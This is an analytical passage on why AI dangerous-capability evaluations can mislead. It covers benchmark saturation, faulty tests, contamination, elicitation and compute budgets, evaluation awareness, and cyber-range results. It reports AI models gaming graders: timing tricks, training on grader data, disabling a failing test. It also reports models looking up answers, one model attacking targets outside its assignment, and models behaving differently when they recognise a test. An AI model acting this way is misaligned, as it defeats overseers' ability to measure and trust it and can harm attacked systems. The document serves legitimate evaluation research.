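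The finding that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated depends heavily on how the researchers calculated the standard error. On a very large test, even a tiny gap between models is statistically clear, so the largest benchmarks would hardly ever count as saturated. To soften this effect, the researchers used the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. Suppose the best model scores 90 percent and the fifth-best 88 percent on a test with 10,000 questions. Their method treats it as a test with 100 questions and gives an index of about 0.82, but with all 10,000 questions the index would be practically zero. When they tried the full number, only 18 percent of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation changed much less, so it is more trustworthy than the count of 29 saturated benchmarks.

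The index also doesn't measure how high the scores are, so five models tied at 20 percent would get the same value as five tied at 99 percent. Akhtar and colleagues call the first case stagnation, and say it is often hard to distinguish from saturation because few benchmarks have a known maximum. The difference matters to a safety team because a hacking test that has stagnated, unlike one that is saturated, could still register the next jump in ability.

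Benchmarks that experts had written or selected were less saturated than others of similar age. Larger benchmarks were also less saturated, although this follows partly from the formula, since more questions mean a smaller standard error. Asking for written answers instead of multiple-choice ones made no meaningful difference.

Cybench consists of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from four hacking competitions. Anthropic ran 35 of them on Claude Mythos Preview, which solved every one in all ten attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 had also scored 100 percent, so the saturated benchmark could not show any difference between the two models.

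Mythos Preview did not outscore the older Opus 4.6 on Cybench, so a developer relying on that comparison would have treated the two models as equally dangerous. Other tests showed a difference. CyberGym gives a model descriptions of 1,507 known flaws in real software and asks it to trigger them. Anthropic reported 83 percent for Mythos Preview and 67 percent for Opus 4.6, although Epoch AI later used a revised figure of 74 percent for Opus 4.6. In a test on Firefox's code, Mythos Preview turned four different bugs into working attacks, while Opus 4.6 could use only one of them, and not reliably.

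### Faulty tasks and hidden ceilings

Scores can also level off below 100 percent if some of the tasks are impossible. Epoch AI corrected for this when it combined hacking benchmarks into a single index. It found that about 5 percent of the flaws in CyberGym had descriptions too vague to identify them, so it treated 95 percent as the maximum score.

The correction for ExploitGym was much larger. This benchmark contains 898 known flaws, and the model has to use each one to run code of its choosing on the target. Its creators did not limit the collection to flaws that allow this, and they estimated that 60 to 70 percent do. Epoch AI set the maximum score at 65 percent, or about 584 flaws. A model that exploits 325 flaws has a raw score of 36 percent but has completed 56 percent of the possible tasks.

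An unnoticed limit on a benchmark's achievable scores can keep models from reaching a threshold meant to trigger stronger safeguards. If a developer set that threshold at 70 percent on ExploitGym, no model could reach it by exploiting the flaws as intended. Scores would level off in the low sixties, and the developer might conclude that models had stopped getting better at writing attacks.

Epoch AI suspects that its correction for CyberGym is still too small. The instructions don't make it very clear that a model must trigger the flaw described rather than another. If any crash counts, the best models succeed at least 95 percent of the time, so the benchmark may be essentially saturated despite its lower official scores.

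Careful reviewers can miss such faults. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems that OpenAI selected in 2024, after three engineers independently reviewed each candidate. A model has to fix a bug in an existing program, and the fix must pass a set of hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4 percent).

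The most common fault was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentioned, so correct fixes failed. Other tests checked for features nobody had asked for.

If all 82 faulty problems were impossible, an honest model could score at most about 84 percent. The leading score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and this limit might explain much of the slowdown. But the auditors examined only problems that o3 often failed, so they would have missed faults that let wrong solutions pass.

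Scoring mistakes can have the same effect. Anthropic found that its Cybench grader had marked some correct answers as wrong, and warned that its new figures might not match its earlier ones. Too little elicitation also lowers scores, but that is a fault in how testers use a benchmark rather than in the benchmark itself.

### Answers in the training data

Contamination has the opposite effect. It happens when a model's training data includes the test questions or their answers, which is hard to avoid if the benchmark's creators took them from public websites.

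OpenAI checked SWE-bench Verified for contamination by using GPT-5 to prompt three other models. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns per problem to elicit details from each model that could only have come from its training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the original human fix or exact wording from the problem description for at least some tasks.

Contamination had also let models pass some of the faulty tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a setting that the description did not mention, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it had learned the setting from the software's release notes. A model that was equally good at programming but had not been trained on those notes could fail. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark after concluding that improvements increasingly reflected how much of it a model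 had been trained on.

Contamination doesn't always raise scores by much, though. Anthropic used a Claude model to compare each solution on SWE-bench Verified and two related benchmarks with the official one and estimate the probability that it had been memorised. When Anthropic removed the most suspicious 8 to 15 percent of the problems, Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 percentage points. Anthropic also found most of the questions and answers of CharXiv Reasoning, a test about scientific charts, in its training data, but Mythos Preview did better on 100 rewritten questions than on the originals. Anthropic was checking its own model and says its detectors are imperfect, but rewriting the questions directly tests whether a model is relying on memory.

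In a dangerous-capability evaluation, contamination mostly causes false alarms. It can also make progress look smaller than it is. If an older model had memorised half the answers, its score would be closer to the new model's, even if the new model was far better at unfamiliar problems. For some threats, memorised knowledge is part of the danger. A model that can recite a published attack on outdated software can help someone attack a company that never installed the update.

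### Scores earned by cheating

Models can also get a high score without doing the task as the testers intended, which researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic reports two new examples from its tests of Mythos Preview on AI research tasks. In one, the model had to speed up the training of a language model, and the grader timed part of its program. Mythos Preview moved all the real work into a function that the program called outside the timed part, so the timed part only had to look up the result. In the other, it had to build a forecasting system. It found the data that the grader would use to check the forecasts and trained the system on it.

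Anthropic's software checked the record of every attempt for signs of cheating, and the company excluded flagged attempts from the final scores. People also reviewed every attempt that received the maximum score. A trick that raised a score by only a few points would be harder for a reviewer to spot.

In late 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched the records of its past evaluations for cheating, using a language model and then human reviewers. On Cybench, it found three cases in which GPT-5 got the answer from solutions people had posted online, and one case involving o3. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini passed five tasks with changes that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the program, in one case by disabling the failing check.

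Successful cheating was fairly rare on most of the benchmarks, but attempts were much more common. Every model that CAISI examined on Cybench tried to guess the hidden string on at least one challenge, and none succeeded. CAISI's search could have missed some cases. NIST, its parent agency, warns that the problem may grow if more capable models also get better at finding new ways to cheat.

Some of these shortcuts would also work in a real attack. On CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on websites with known flaws, GPT-4o was supposed to write a request that would trap the server in an endless loop. It instead sent the server an endless stream of random data, and the server stopped responding. The score overstated GPT-4o's ability to exploit that flaw, but a real server would have gone offline either way. Looking up the answer, as a model can on a Cybench challenge, wouldn't work against a network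 whose flaws are still unknown, because nobody has posted instructions for breaking into it. Reviewers therefore need to check whether a shortcut would exist outside the test before they discard a success.

### Whether a test measures the ability it names

Even a benchmark with fair tasks and accurate scoring may measure something other than what its name suggests. Psychologists call how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure its construct validity. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences.

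About 78 percent of the benchmark papers defined the ability they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Only 53 percent gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

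The reviewers often had to make judgement calls, and when two of them assessed the same paper, their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Bean and colleagues also left out tests that companies release without peer review, such as those that appear only in system cards. Their figures therefore describe academic practice and don't show how many dangerous-capability evaluations have the same weaknesses.

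One of their examples shows how a test can mislead without containing any errors. Many mathematics benchmarks reuse questions from exams that forbid calculators, so the examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A high score wouldn't predict how a model does with larger numbers. Capture-the-flag challenges have a similar limitation because the solver knows the designer has put a weakness in the system. A real attacker may spend weeks on a network without knowing whether it has a usable flaw.

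More recent audits suggest that such problems are common in the benchmarks developers use most. Akhtar and colleagues found documented faults, including wrong answers, ambiguous questions and contamination, in 40 of the 60 benchmarks they examined. Those 40 were more often saturated than the rest, but they were also older on average, so the faults may not have caused the saturation. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) addresses how to measure validity.

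### Safety tests that track general ability

Tests with different names may all measure the same general ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked this for safety benchmarks in *Safetywashing*. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen ordinary benchmarks into one capability score, which captured about 71 percent of the variation between the models. They scored each safety benchmark so that higher meant safer, then calculated the correlation between its ranking of the models and their ranking by capability score. A correlation of 100 percent means the two rankings are the same, and −100 percent means they are reversed.

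| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | 81.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get round safety training | −31.4% |
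| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons | −87.5% |

The ordinary benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with each other, so the first three tests in the table behave like general capability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability. A company could raise its scores on these benchmarks by training a larger model and then present the result as progress on safety, which the researchers call safetywashing.

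A high correlation doesn't prove a benchmark is bad. If models become more truthful as they become more capable, a good test of truthfulness should show it. Ren and colleagues accept this, but argue that safety researchers should then concentrate on problems that larger models won't solve. They recommend that the creators of new safety benchmarks report the correlation.

The result for WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is the most relevant to inability claims. The benchmark asks multiple-choice questions about weapons-related biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and more capable models answered more of them correctly. This is expected of a test of dangerous knowledge, but it means that a low score is mostly evidence that the model is weak in general, which a safety team would already know.

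The correlations might be lower among the models for which release decisions are hardest. The study's models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to some of the largest open models of the time, and almost any test of knowledge would rank such a varied group similarly. Among a few leading models of similar overall strength, differences in a particular skill could affect the ranking much more.

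Epoch AI's later general capabilities index depends on the same pattern, since one number per model can only summarise many benchmarks if their scores tend to rise together. Bean and colleagues point to early attempts to statistically separate particular abilities from the general one. Separating them would be more useful for safety claims, which are about a particular danger.

### Harder, private and renewed tests

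A common reply to these criticisms is that developers need better tests rather than a different kind of evidence. Test creators could make the tests harder, keep the questions secret, or replace the tests regularly. OpenAI is investing in privately written benchmarks, and Akhtar and colleagues recommend periodic updates.

Harder tests restore the ability to tell models apart. On CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attack scenarios from the security company Irregular, Epoch AI lists success rates of 16.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, 29.2 percent for Mythos Preview and 36.7 percent for Mythos 5.

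Leading models may soon use up that room. In Epoch AI's formula for expected scores, with the steepness of 0.2 used in the earlier example, a model's score rises from 10 to 90 percent as its ability increases by 22 points. At the recent pace of about 15 points a year, the leading models would make that gain in about 18 months. If they already scored 30 percent when the test came out, they would reach 90 percent in about a year.

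Hacking benchmarks reportedly become outdated even faster. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports a claim by the co-founder of the security company Armadin that its agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. Armadin sells AI-driven security testing, so it benefits if people believe this. Akhtar and colleagues' data also suggest that new benchmarks don't stay useful for long. In their data, 43 percent of benchmarks less than two years old were already saturated, compared with 55 percent of those more than five years old, a difference that could be due to chance.

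The evidence on keeping test questions secret is weaker. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between private and public benchmarks, but only four of their 60 were private, so they could easily have missed a real benefit. Secrecy makes it harder for models to memorise the answers, but a benchmark can still saturate as models get better at the tasks.

Secrecy doesn't prevent scoring errors. CAISI found loopholes in CVE-Bench while using its own non-public version. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Verified because its engineers could read the problems and the tests. Outsiders can't check a private benchmark this way, so they have to trust the developer's claim that a low score reflects the model and not a broken test. Frequently replacing the tasks adds work, because each new set needs the same checks.

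The tasks in a rule-out evaluation also can't be harder than causing the harm itself. Once models pass the hardest test that meets this condition, a harder test can still be used to compare them, but failing it doesn't show that a model is safe. A model might fail every attempt to break into a well-defended bank and still be able to shut down a hospital that hasn't updated its software in years.

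## Experiments on how far test scores understate a model

Even a benchmark with fair tasks and correct scoring measures a model together with the prompts, software, tools and computing budget that the testers provide, so another team can get a very different score from the same model.

A claim that a model can't do something covers everyone who will use the model, so testers need to elicit the best score that a capable user could get. If the developer's testers get a model to solve 7 of 40 hacking challenges and a customer later gets it to solve 20, any claim that it could solve only 7 was already false at release. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* therefore says testers should match the effort of a motivated bad actor. It acknowledges that this gives no clear stopping point, since there will always be some further way to raise the score.

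In 2023, before current agents existed, Davidson and colleagues reviewed techniques for improving a finished model, such as better prompts and access to tools, and estimated how much extra training compute would have produced each gain. Most of the gains were equivalent to increasing training compute more than fivefold. A single gain of that size would use up most of the sixfold compute buffer in Anthropic's 2023 policy without anyone training a new model.

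### Prompts and scaffolds

Wording alone can make a test understate a model's ability. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave models transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1.

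An earlier project had chosen five questions that worked well on GPT-4.1 and used them on every model. For each model, Li and colleagues instead searched all combinations of up to five questions from a list of 20, then checked the best set on held-out transcripts. The fixed questions understated some models by up to 0.08, more than half the gap of 0.13 between the weakest and strongest of the 12 models. On GPT-5.4, the fixed questions did about as well as the tailored set. The researchers couldn't tell in advance which models a fixed set would suit, so a developer that reuses old prompts on a new model doesn't know how much they understate it.

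Scaffolds can matter far more. In one of Anthropic's tests of AI research ability, a model has to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview converts the speedups into hours of expert work. A 4-fold speedup counts as one hour, a 200-fold speedup as eight hours, and a 300-fold speedup as forty hours.

| Model | Scaffold | Best speedup | Highest mark passed |
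|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Standard | 252 times | 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 190 times | 1 hour |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Experimental | 427 times | 40 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Standard | 399 times | 40 hours |

Opus 4.6 fell short of a day's expert work (eight hours) with the standard scaffold but exceeded a week's (forty hours) with the experimental one. A developer using either threshold to rule out a dangerous ability would have cleared the model if it had tested with the standard scaffold, but not with the experimental one.

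The scaffold also changes the ranking. Opus 4.6 did worse than its predecessor on the standard scaffold, but on the experimental one it did better than Mythos Preview did on the standard one. Anthropic lists no experimental results for the other two models, so these figures don't show which of the three is best at the task.

Luck may account for some of the gap. These are best results, which tend to rise with the number of attempts, and 190 is only 5 percent below the eight-hour mark. Luck is less likely to explain the forty-hour mark, which is 58 percent above the standard result.

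Anthropic didn't base its decisions about Mythos Preview on this test. Anthropic's recent models pass the thresholds on nearly every task in the suite, so the suite can no longer show that they lack the ability. But a developer could have the same problem with any test whose thresholds are still in use.

### Feedback from tools

Much of a tool's value is that a model can use it to check whether its last attempt worked. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the effect of this feedback on six models and five benchmarks. They let the models submit up to 999 answers to each problem. In half the runs, the model learned after each submission whether it was right.

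On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions written by experts, repeated submissions without feedback raised the share of problems solved by 9.3 percentage points over first answers. With feedback, the gain was 25.2 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, the gains were 12.7 points without feedback and 16.0 with it. Feedback probably added less there because the models could already run code and check whether it worked.

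The feedback came from an answer key, which an attacker doesn't have. A hacker gets similar feedback from the target, but someone following laboratory instructions usually doesn't.

McFadyen and colleagues also counted a problem as solved if any submission was correct. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Counting the best of many answers is therefore a fair way to test how much a model helps with hacking, but it would exaggerate the help a model gives someone who can't tell which answer is right.

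### Computing budgets

Testers usually limit the number of tokens a model may use on each task. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint project with the security company Irregular, raised this limit to 50 million tokens for hacking tasks. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. About 8 percent of the tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

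AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent of the time with 50 million. In the invented test of 40 challenges, the model would solve 2 with the smaller token budget and 12, the developer's warning threshold, with the larger one.

A run at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, five runs on each of the 71 challenges in AISI's hacking suite would cost about $3,550 per model, which a large developer can easily afford. Costs rise quickly for longer tasks, and because scores rise logarithmically with spending, each further gain of the same size costs twice as much as the last.

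To help decide when to stop, Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It is high at small budgets because few runs succeed, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. If ten runs at $10 each produce two successes, each success costs $50, which any serious attacker could afford.

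The budget has an even larger effect on time horizons. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that the best models have an 80 percent time horizon on hacking tasks of about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. This sevenfold difference is about 2.8 doublings, or roughly 13 months of progress at the doubling time of 4.7 months that AISI estimated in February 2026. In the earlier example, the safety buffer between the 4-hour warning and the 16-hour danger level was only two doublings. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because the longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours and only six tasks take eight hours or more.

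A tight token limit affects long tasks most, because the tokens a model needs grow with the time a person would need for the same task. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions. The longest tasks are also often the closest to a real attack. No model completed AISI's 20-hour simulated network attack with a budget below 30 million tokens.

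Newer models also benefit more from a large token budget. For models from the past year, AISI found that the time horizon grew about 60 percent faster when it measured with 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. Relative assessments, which compare a new model with an older one, can therefore mislead, because two models that score the same with a small budget may score very differently with a large one.

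AISI nevertheless keeps the lower limit for its main trend line. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that a fixed limit keeps results comparable over time, and that without it the newest models succeed too often for anyone to calculate their time horizons. These are good reasons to use the lower limit for measuring a trend, but a claim that a model can't do something needs the measurement at the higher limit.

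More tokens don't help everywhere. McFadyen and colleagues compared the largest budget usual for each benchmark with a larger one of their own:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
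| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The usual budgets for TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro were already large, which partly explains the small gains. HealthBench scores hardly changed with a budget 625 times as large. The FrontierMath figure is rough because it comes from only 12 problems. AISI suspects that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running an exploit, and much less when feedback is weak. The results from hacking therefore may not carry over to biology.

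Even in hacking, the gains from using more tokens may eventually level off. All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined on capture-the-flag challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* also reports steady gains without a plateau in simulated network attacks. But a newer version of Mythos Preview leveled off in one of these simulations after completing most of the attack.

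### Fine-tuning

A tester can also train the model on the task. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) tested how well this works on models built with a known hidden ability. The models did a task well only when the prompt contained a password and otherwise imitated a much weaker model. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality examples, without the password, was often enough to bring out the full ability and could even unlock abilities behind other passwords.

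This is encouraging for developers, but fine-tuning was less reliable without good examples, which are hard to get once a model is better than the experts who would write them. For hacking, testers could probably use the model's own successful attempts instead, since it is easy to see which ones worked. A password is also an artificial lock, and an ability that a model fails to show for some other reason may be harder to bring out.

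### Wrong settings and wrong versions

Ordinary mistakes can also make test scores understate a model. While testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that its software had been limiting every model to a context of 200,000 tokens, including models that could handle 1 million. A model's context is the text it can take into account at once, so a shorter one can make it lose track of a long task. Anthropic reran the tests on Opus 4.6, which was already on the market, and updated that model's scores. The new scores didn't change Anthropic's earlier conclusions, but they could have if the case had been closer.

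Another mistake is to test one version of a model and draw conclusions about another. Outside testers often receive a checkpoint, a copy saved before training is finished. Some early comparisons between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 used a checkpoint, and sceptics took the similar hacking scores as evidence that Anthropic had exaggerated the model's abilities. Epoch AI pointed out that their criticism was correct for the checkpoint but not for the stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners.

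AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also described an earlier checkpoint, which completed one simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The newer checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10. That difference could be chance, but the newer checkpoint also completed a second simulation that the earlier one had not completed.

An outside tester that wants to publish before a release may have to use an early checkpoint. A safety case should therefore identify the exact model version that produced each result. If the developer keeps training the model after the outside tests, it should repeat the most important ones.

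### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

Testers can avoid all these mistakes and still get a misleading result if the model recognises that it is being tested (known as "evaluation awareness") and behaves differently because of it. It might deliberately underperform on a test of ability, or behave better than usual on a test of conduct. Either makes the test less valid, because a test is supposed to predict behaviour in real use.

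The simplest measure is how often a model's written reasoning mentions that it may be in a test. This gives a lower bound, since a model can recognise a test without writing that down. Li and colleagues' method of asking the model directly gives something closer to an upper bound, because the question makes the model consider the possibility. The 12 models they tested scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did best in its family.

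These scores depend on details that have little to do with awareness. In one experiment, every model rated transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Overall, the model that wrote a transcript accounted for 11 percent of the variation in ratings of real-use transcripts.

Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it is aware of being tested by training a simple classifier, called a probe, on its internal activity. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes distinguished test prompts from real-use prompts in all six models, with AUROC above 0.7. This shows that the models represent the difference internally, but not that the representation affects their behavior.

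*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared several measures of evaluation awareness across 37 open models and found that only 1 of 15 pairs of measures was significantly correlated. A rate of awareness therefore means little unless we know how the researchers measured it.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has produced many of the published rates. The GPT-5 rates below come from its *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, and the GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra rates come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Li and colleagues quote the rates for the two Claude models from 2025, and Anthropic did its own measurements of Mythos Preview.

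| Model | Measure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | Written awareness in Apollo's tests for scheming | Up to a third of runs |
| GPT-5 (2025) | Awareness of an alignment test, in Apollo's tests | 14% of samples |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Written awareness in Anthropic's tests, from early to late in training | 20% rising to 80% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | Written or internal signs in simulated conversations | 7.6% of turns |
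| GPT-5.5 (2026) | Written awareness in Apollo's tests for deception and sabotage | 27.7% of samples |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | As for GPT-5.5, at the same reasoning effort | 41.1% of samples |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | As for GPT-5.5, at maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% of samples |

Only the GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra figures at the same effort can be safely compared, and the rate rose by about half between them. Mythos Preview's figure is low partly because it is a share of turns, and a long conversation can contain many turns without any sign of awareness. Another 9.4 percent of its turns were too ambiguous to classify.

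Models seem less likely to recognize a test when it is more realistic. OpenAI rebuilt 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past work and had its models redo the final step. GPT-6 Astra showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 percent of these simulations and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.8 percent, compared with 0.76 percent in the original work. Realistic tests may get harder to build, though. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models are better at detecting tests, with the improvement following a power law.

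### Whether awareness changes behaviour

The most direct evidence comes from suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested. Anthropic recorded the internal activity of an early version of Mythos Preview on pairs of similar prompts. In one prompt of each pair, an agent recognised that it was in a test, and in the other it didn't. The difference between the recordings gave a pattern associated with awareness. Anthropic then weakened this pattern during simulated conversations with the model, and did the same with unrelated patterns as a control.

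With its awareness of being tested suppressed, the model wrote less about being in a test and misbehaved moderately more. Most of the increase came from helping users with harmful requests. Deception rose only slightly, and power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. The model still misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did normally.

The ordinary test therefore probably made Mythos Preview look somewhat safer than it was, but not enough to change how it compared with the older model. Another possible explanation is that the same internal pattern also makes a model suspicious of users, in which case weakening that pattern would make the model more compliant whether or not it thought it was in a test.

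In the 2025 talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes an experiment in which a model's covert behaviour increased after researchers edited its written reasoning to remove the passages about being in a test.

Simple correlations are less reliable. Across all of Apollo Research's tests, GPT-5 was less deceptive in samples where it mentioned an alignment test, but Apollo found no consistent link within individual scenarios. If the scenarios that are easier to recognise as tests also give a model less reason to deceive, awareness will correlate with honesty even if it has no effect. Apollo no longer treats the overall correlation as clear evidence that awareness improved GPT-5's behaviour.

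OpenAI found a similar result in its coding simulations, where GPT-6 Astra had 53 percent fewer serious cases of misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol (34 versus 73). The reduction was about 57 percent on tasks where neither model mentioned being tested. Written awareness of testing therefore doesn't explain why Astra did better, although awareness it didn't write down still could.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. In simulated hacking exercises that AISI ran for OpenAI, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs. It often considered that the environment might be a simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that the environment is simulated, the test overstates the danger. AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the results, and noted that other models had mistaken real systems for simulated ones.

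Testers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested matters. According to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025), Anthropic did not think that Sonnet 4.5's awareness undermined its assessment that the model was safe, though it called for more realistic tests. Apollo couldn't rule out that awareness was partly responsible for the model's low deception rates. Apollo was more pessimistic about GPT-6 Astra, and didn't regard low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction, because awareness was high and testing lasted only three days. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* argues that awareness compromises the conclusions of evaluations unless developers counteract it.

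The essay *Eval-unawareness ≠ Eval-invariance* argues that developers should instead aim for models that behave the same way whether or not they recognise a test, because a sufficiently capable model will probably always be able to recognise one. A safety case needs this consistency, but it is harder to check because the developer also has to know how the model behaves in real use.

Most of this evidence concerns conduct, and none of these experiments found a model scoring lower on a test of dangerous ability because it had recognised the test. Test awareness is therefore a more immediate problem for the claim that a model won't cause harm than for the claim that it can't. Developers can also partly check for hidden ability by fine-tuning on good examples, but they have no equally direct way to check whether good conduct will last outside the test.

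### Hidden abilities and emergent ones

An ability that better elicitation reveals can look just like one that emerges with scale, because in both cases scores stay low for a while and then jump without warning. A developer that changes both the model and the scaffold between two tests can't tell which caused the jump. On the kernel task, a developer that tested Opus 4.5 with the standard scaffold and Opus 4.6 with the experimental one would have seen the speedup rise from 252 to 427. It might have credited the new model, even though Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5 when both used the standard scaffold.

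Whether an ability emerges in a new model or is elicited from an old one matters most for models that people are already using. If it emerges in a new model, the claim that the old model lacks it is still true, and the developer has a chance to find the ability before release. If someone finds a better way to elicit it from the old model, the claim was wrong all along, and every user may already have access to the ability. Developers therefore need to test each new model and retest old ones when scaffolds improve or computing gets cheaper. If anyone can download a model, developers can't undo its release, even if retesting reveals a danger.

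A new model may gain an ability that shows up only when someone spends 30 million tokens on a task. If the developer always stops its tests at 2.5 million, it might first notice the ability in the next model, after people have been using the earlier one for months.

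## Simulated attacks, human trials and field data

Better elicitation raises a model's score on the tasks testers chose, but it doesn't make those tasks more realistic. To find out whether a high-scoring model could do damage, or help someone else do it, researchers have to study conditions closer to those in which the harm would occur. Some build whole computer networks for models to attack. Others give people a model to use on a difficult task, or record what happens once organisations start using one. These studies cost much more than benchmarks and yield far fewer results, which don't always match benchmark scores.

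### The 32-step network

A capture-the-flag challenge mostly tests one skill at a time. A cyber range is a simulated network that a model must attack from start to finish, which also requires it to plan and to recover when something fails. Experts build the AI Security Institute's ranges by linking machines, services and security flaws so that each stage of the attack makes the next one possible. The model starts with access to the network.

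One of these ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from a first survey of the machines to control of all of them. In its first tests of Claude Mythos Preview, AISI gave the model ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. The model took over the whole network in three of them, which no model had done before, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Cybench could not show this difference because both models had scored 100 percent on it.

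With only ten attempts per model, the full takeovers are limited evidence of that difference. Opus 4.6's ten failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 26 percent, and three successes in ten are compatible with any rate from about 7 to 65 percent. The step counts are more informative because they also measure how far the model got in failed attempts.

They may also show where models get stuck. If all 32 steps were equally hard and an attempt ended at the first failure, a model that averaged 16 steps would get each step right about 95 percent of the time. It would then finish about two attempts in ten, but Opus 4.6 finished none. This could be bad luck, which would happen about 9 percent of the time, but we would also expect it if most attempts stop at a few especially hard steps.

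On Cooling Tower, a second range that imitates an industrial control system, AISI found that Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network before it could attack the industrial equipment. The test therefore didn't measure whether the model could sabotage a factory. A developer couldn't use the failure as evidence that the model lacked this ability, and AISI warned against that conclusion.

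The later checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. In an earlier comparison reported by gentic.news, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 percent on expert capture-the-flag tasks and achieved 2 takeovers in ten attempts, while Mythos Preview scored 68.6 percent and achieved 3. The two models were close on both kinds of test, and ten attempts are too few to rank them, but the range results did establish that two companies had models capable of a takeover. AISI concluded that the recent gains were not limited to one model family, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

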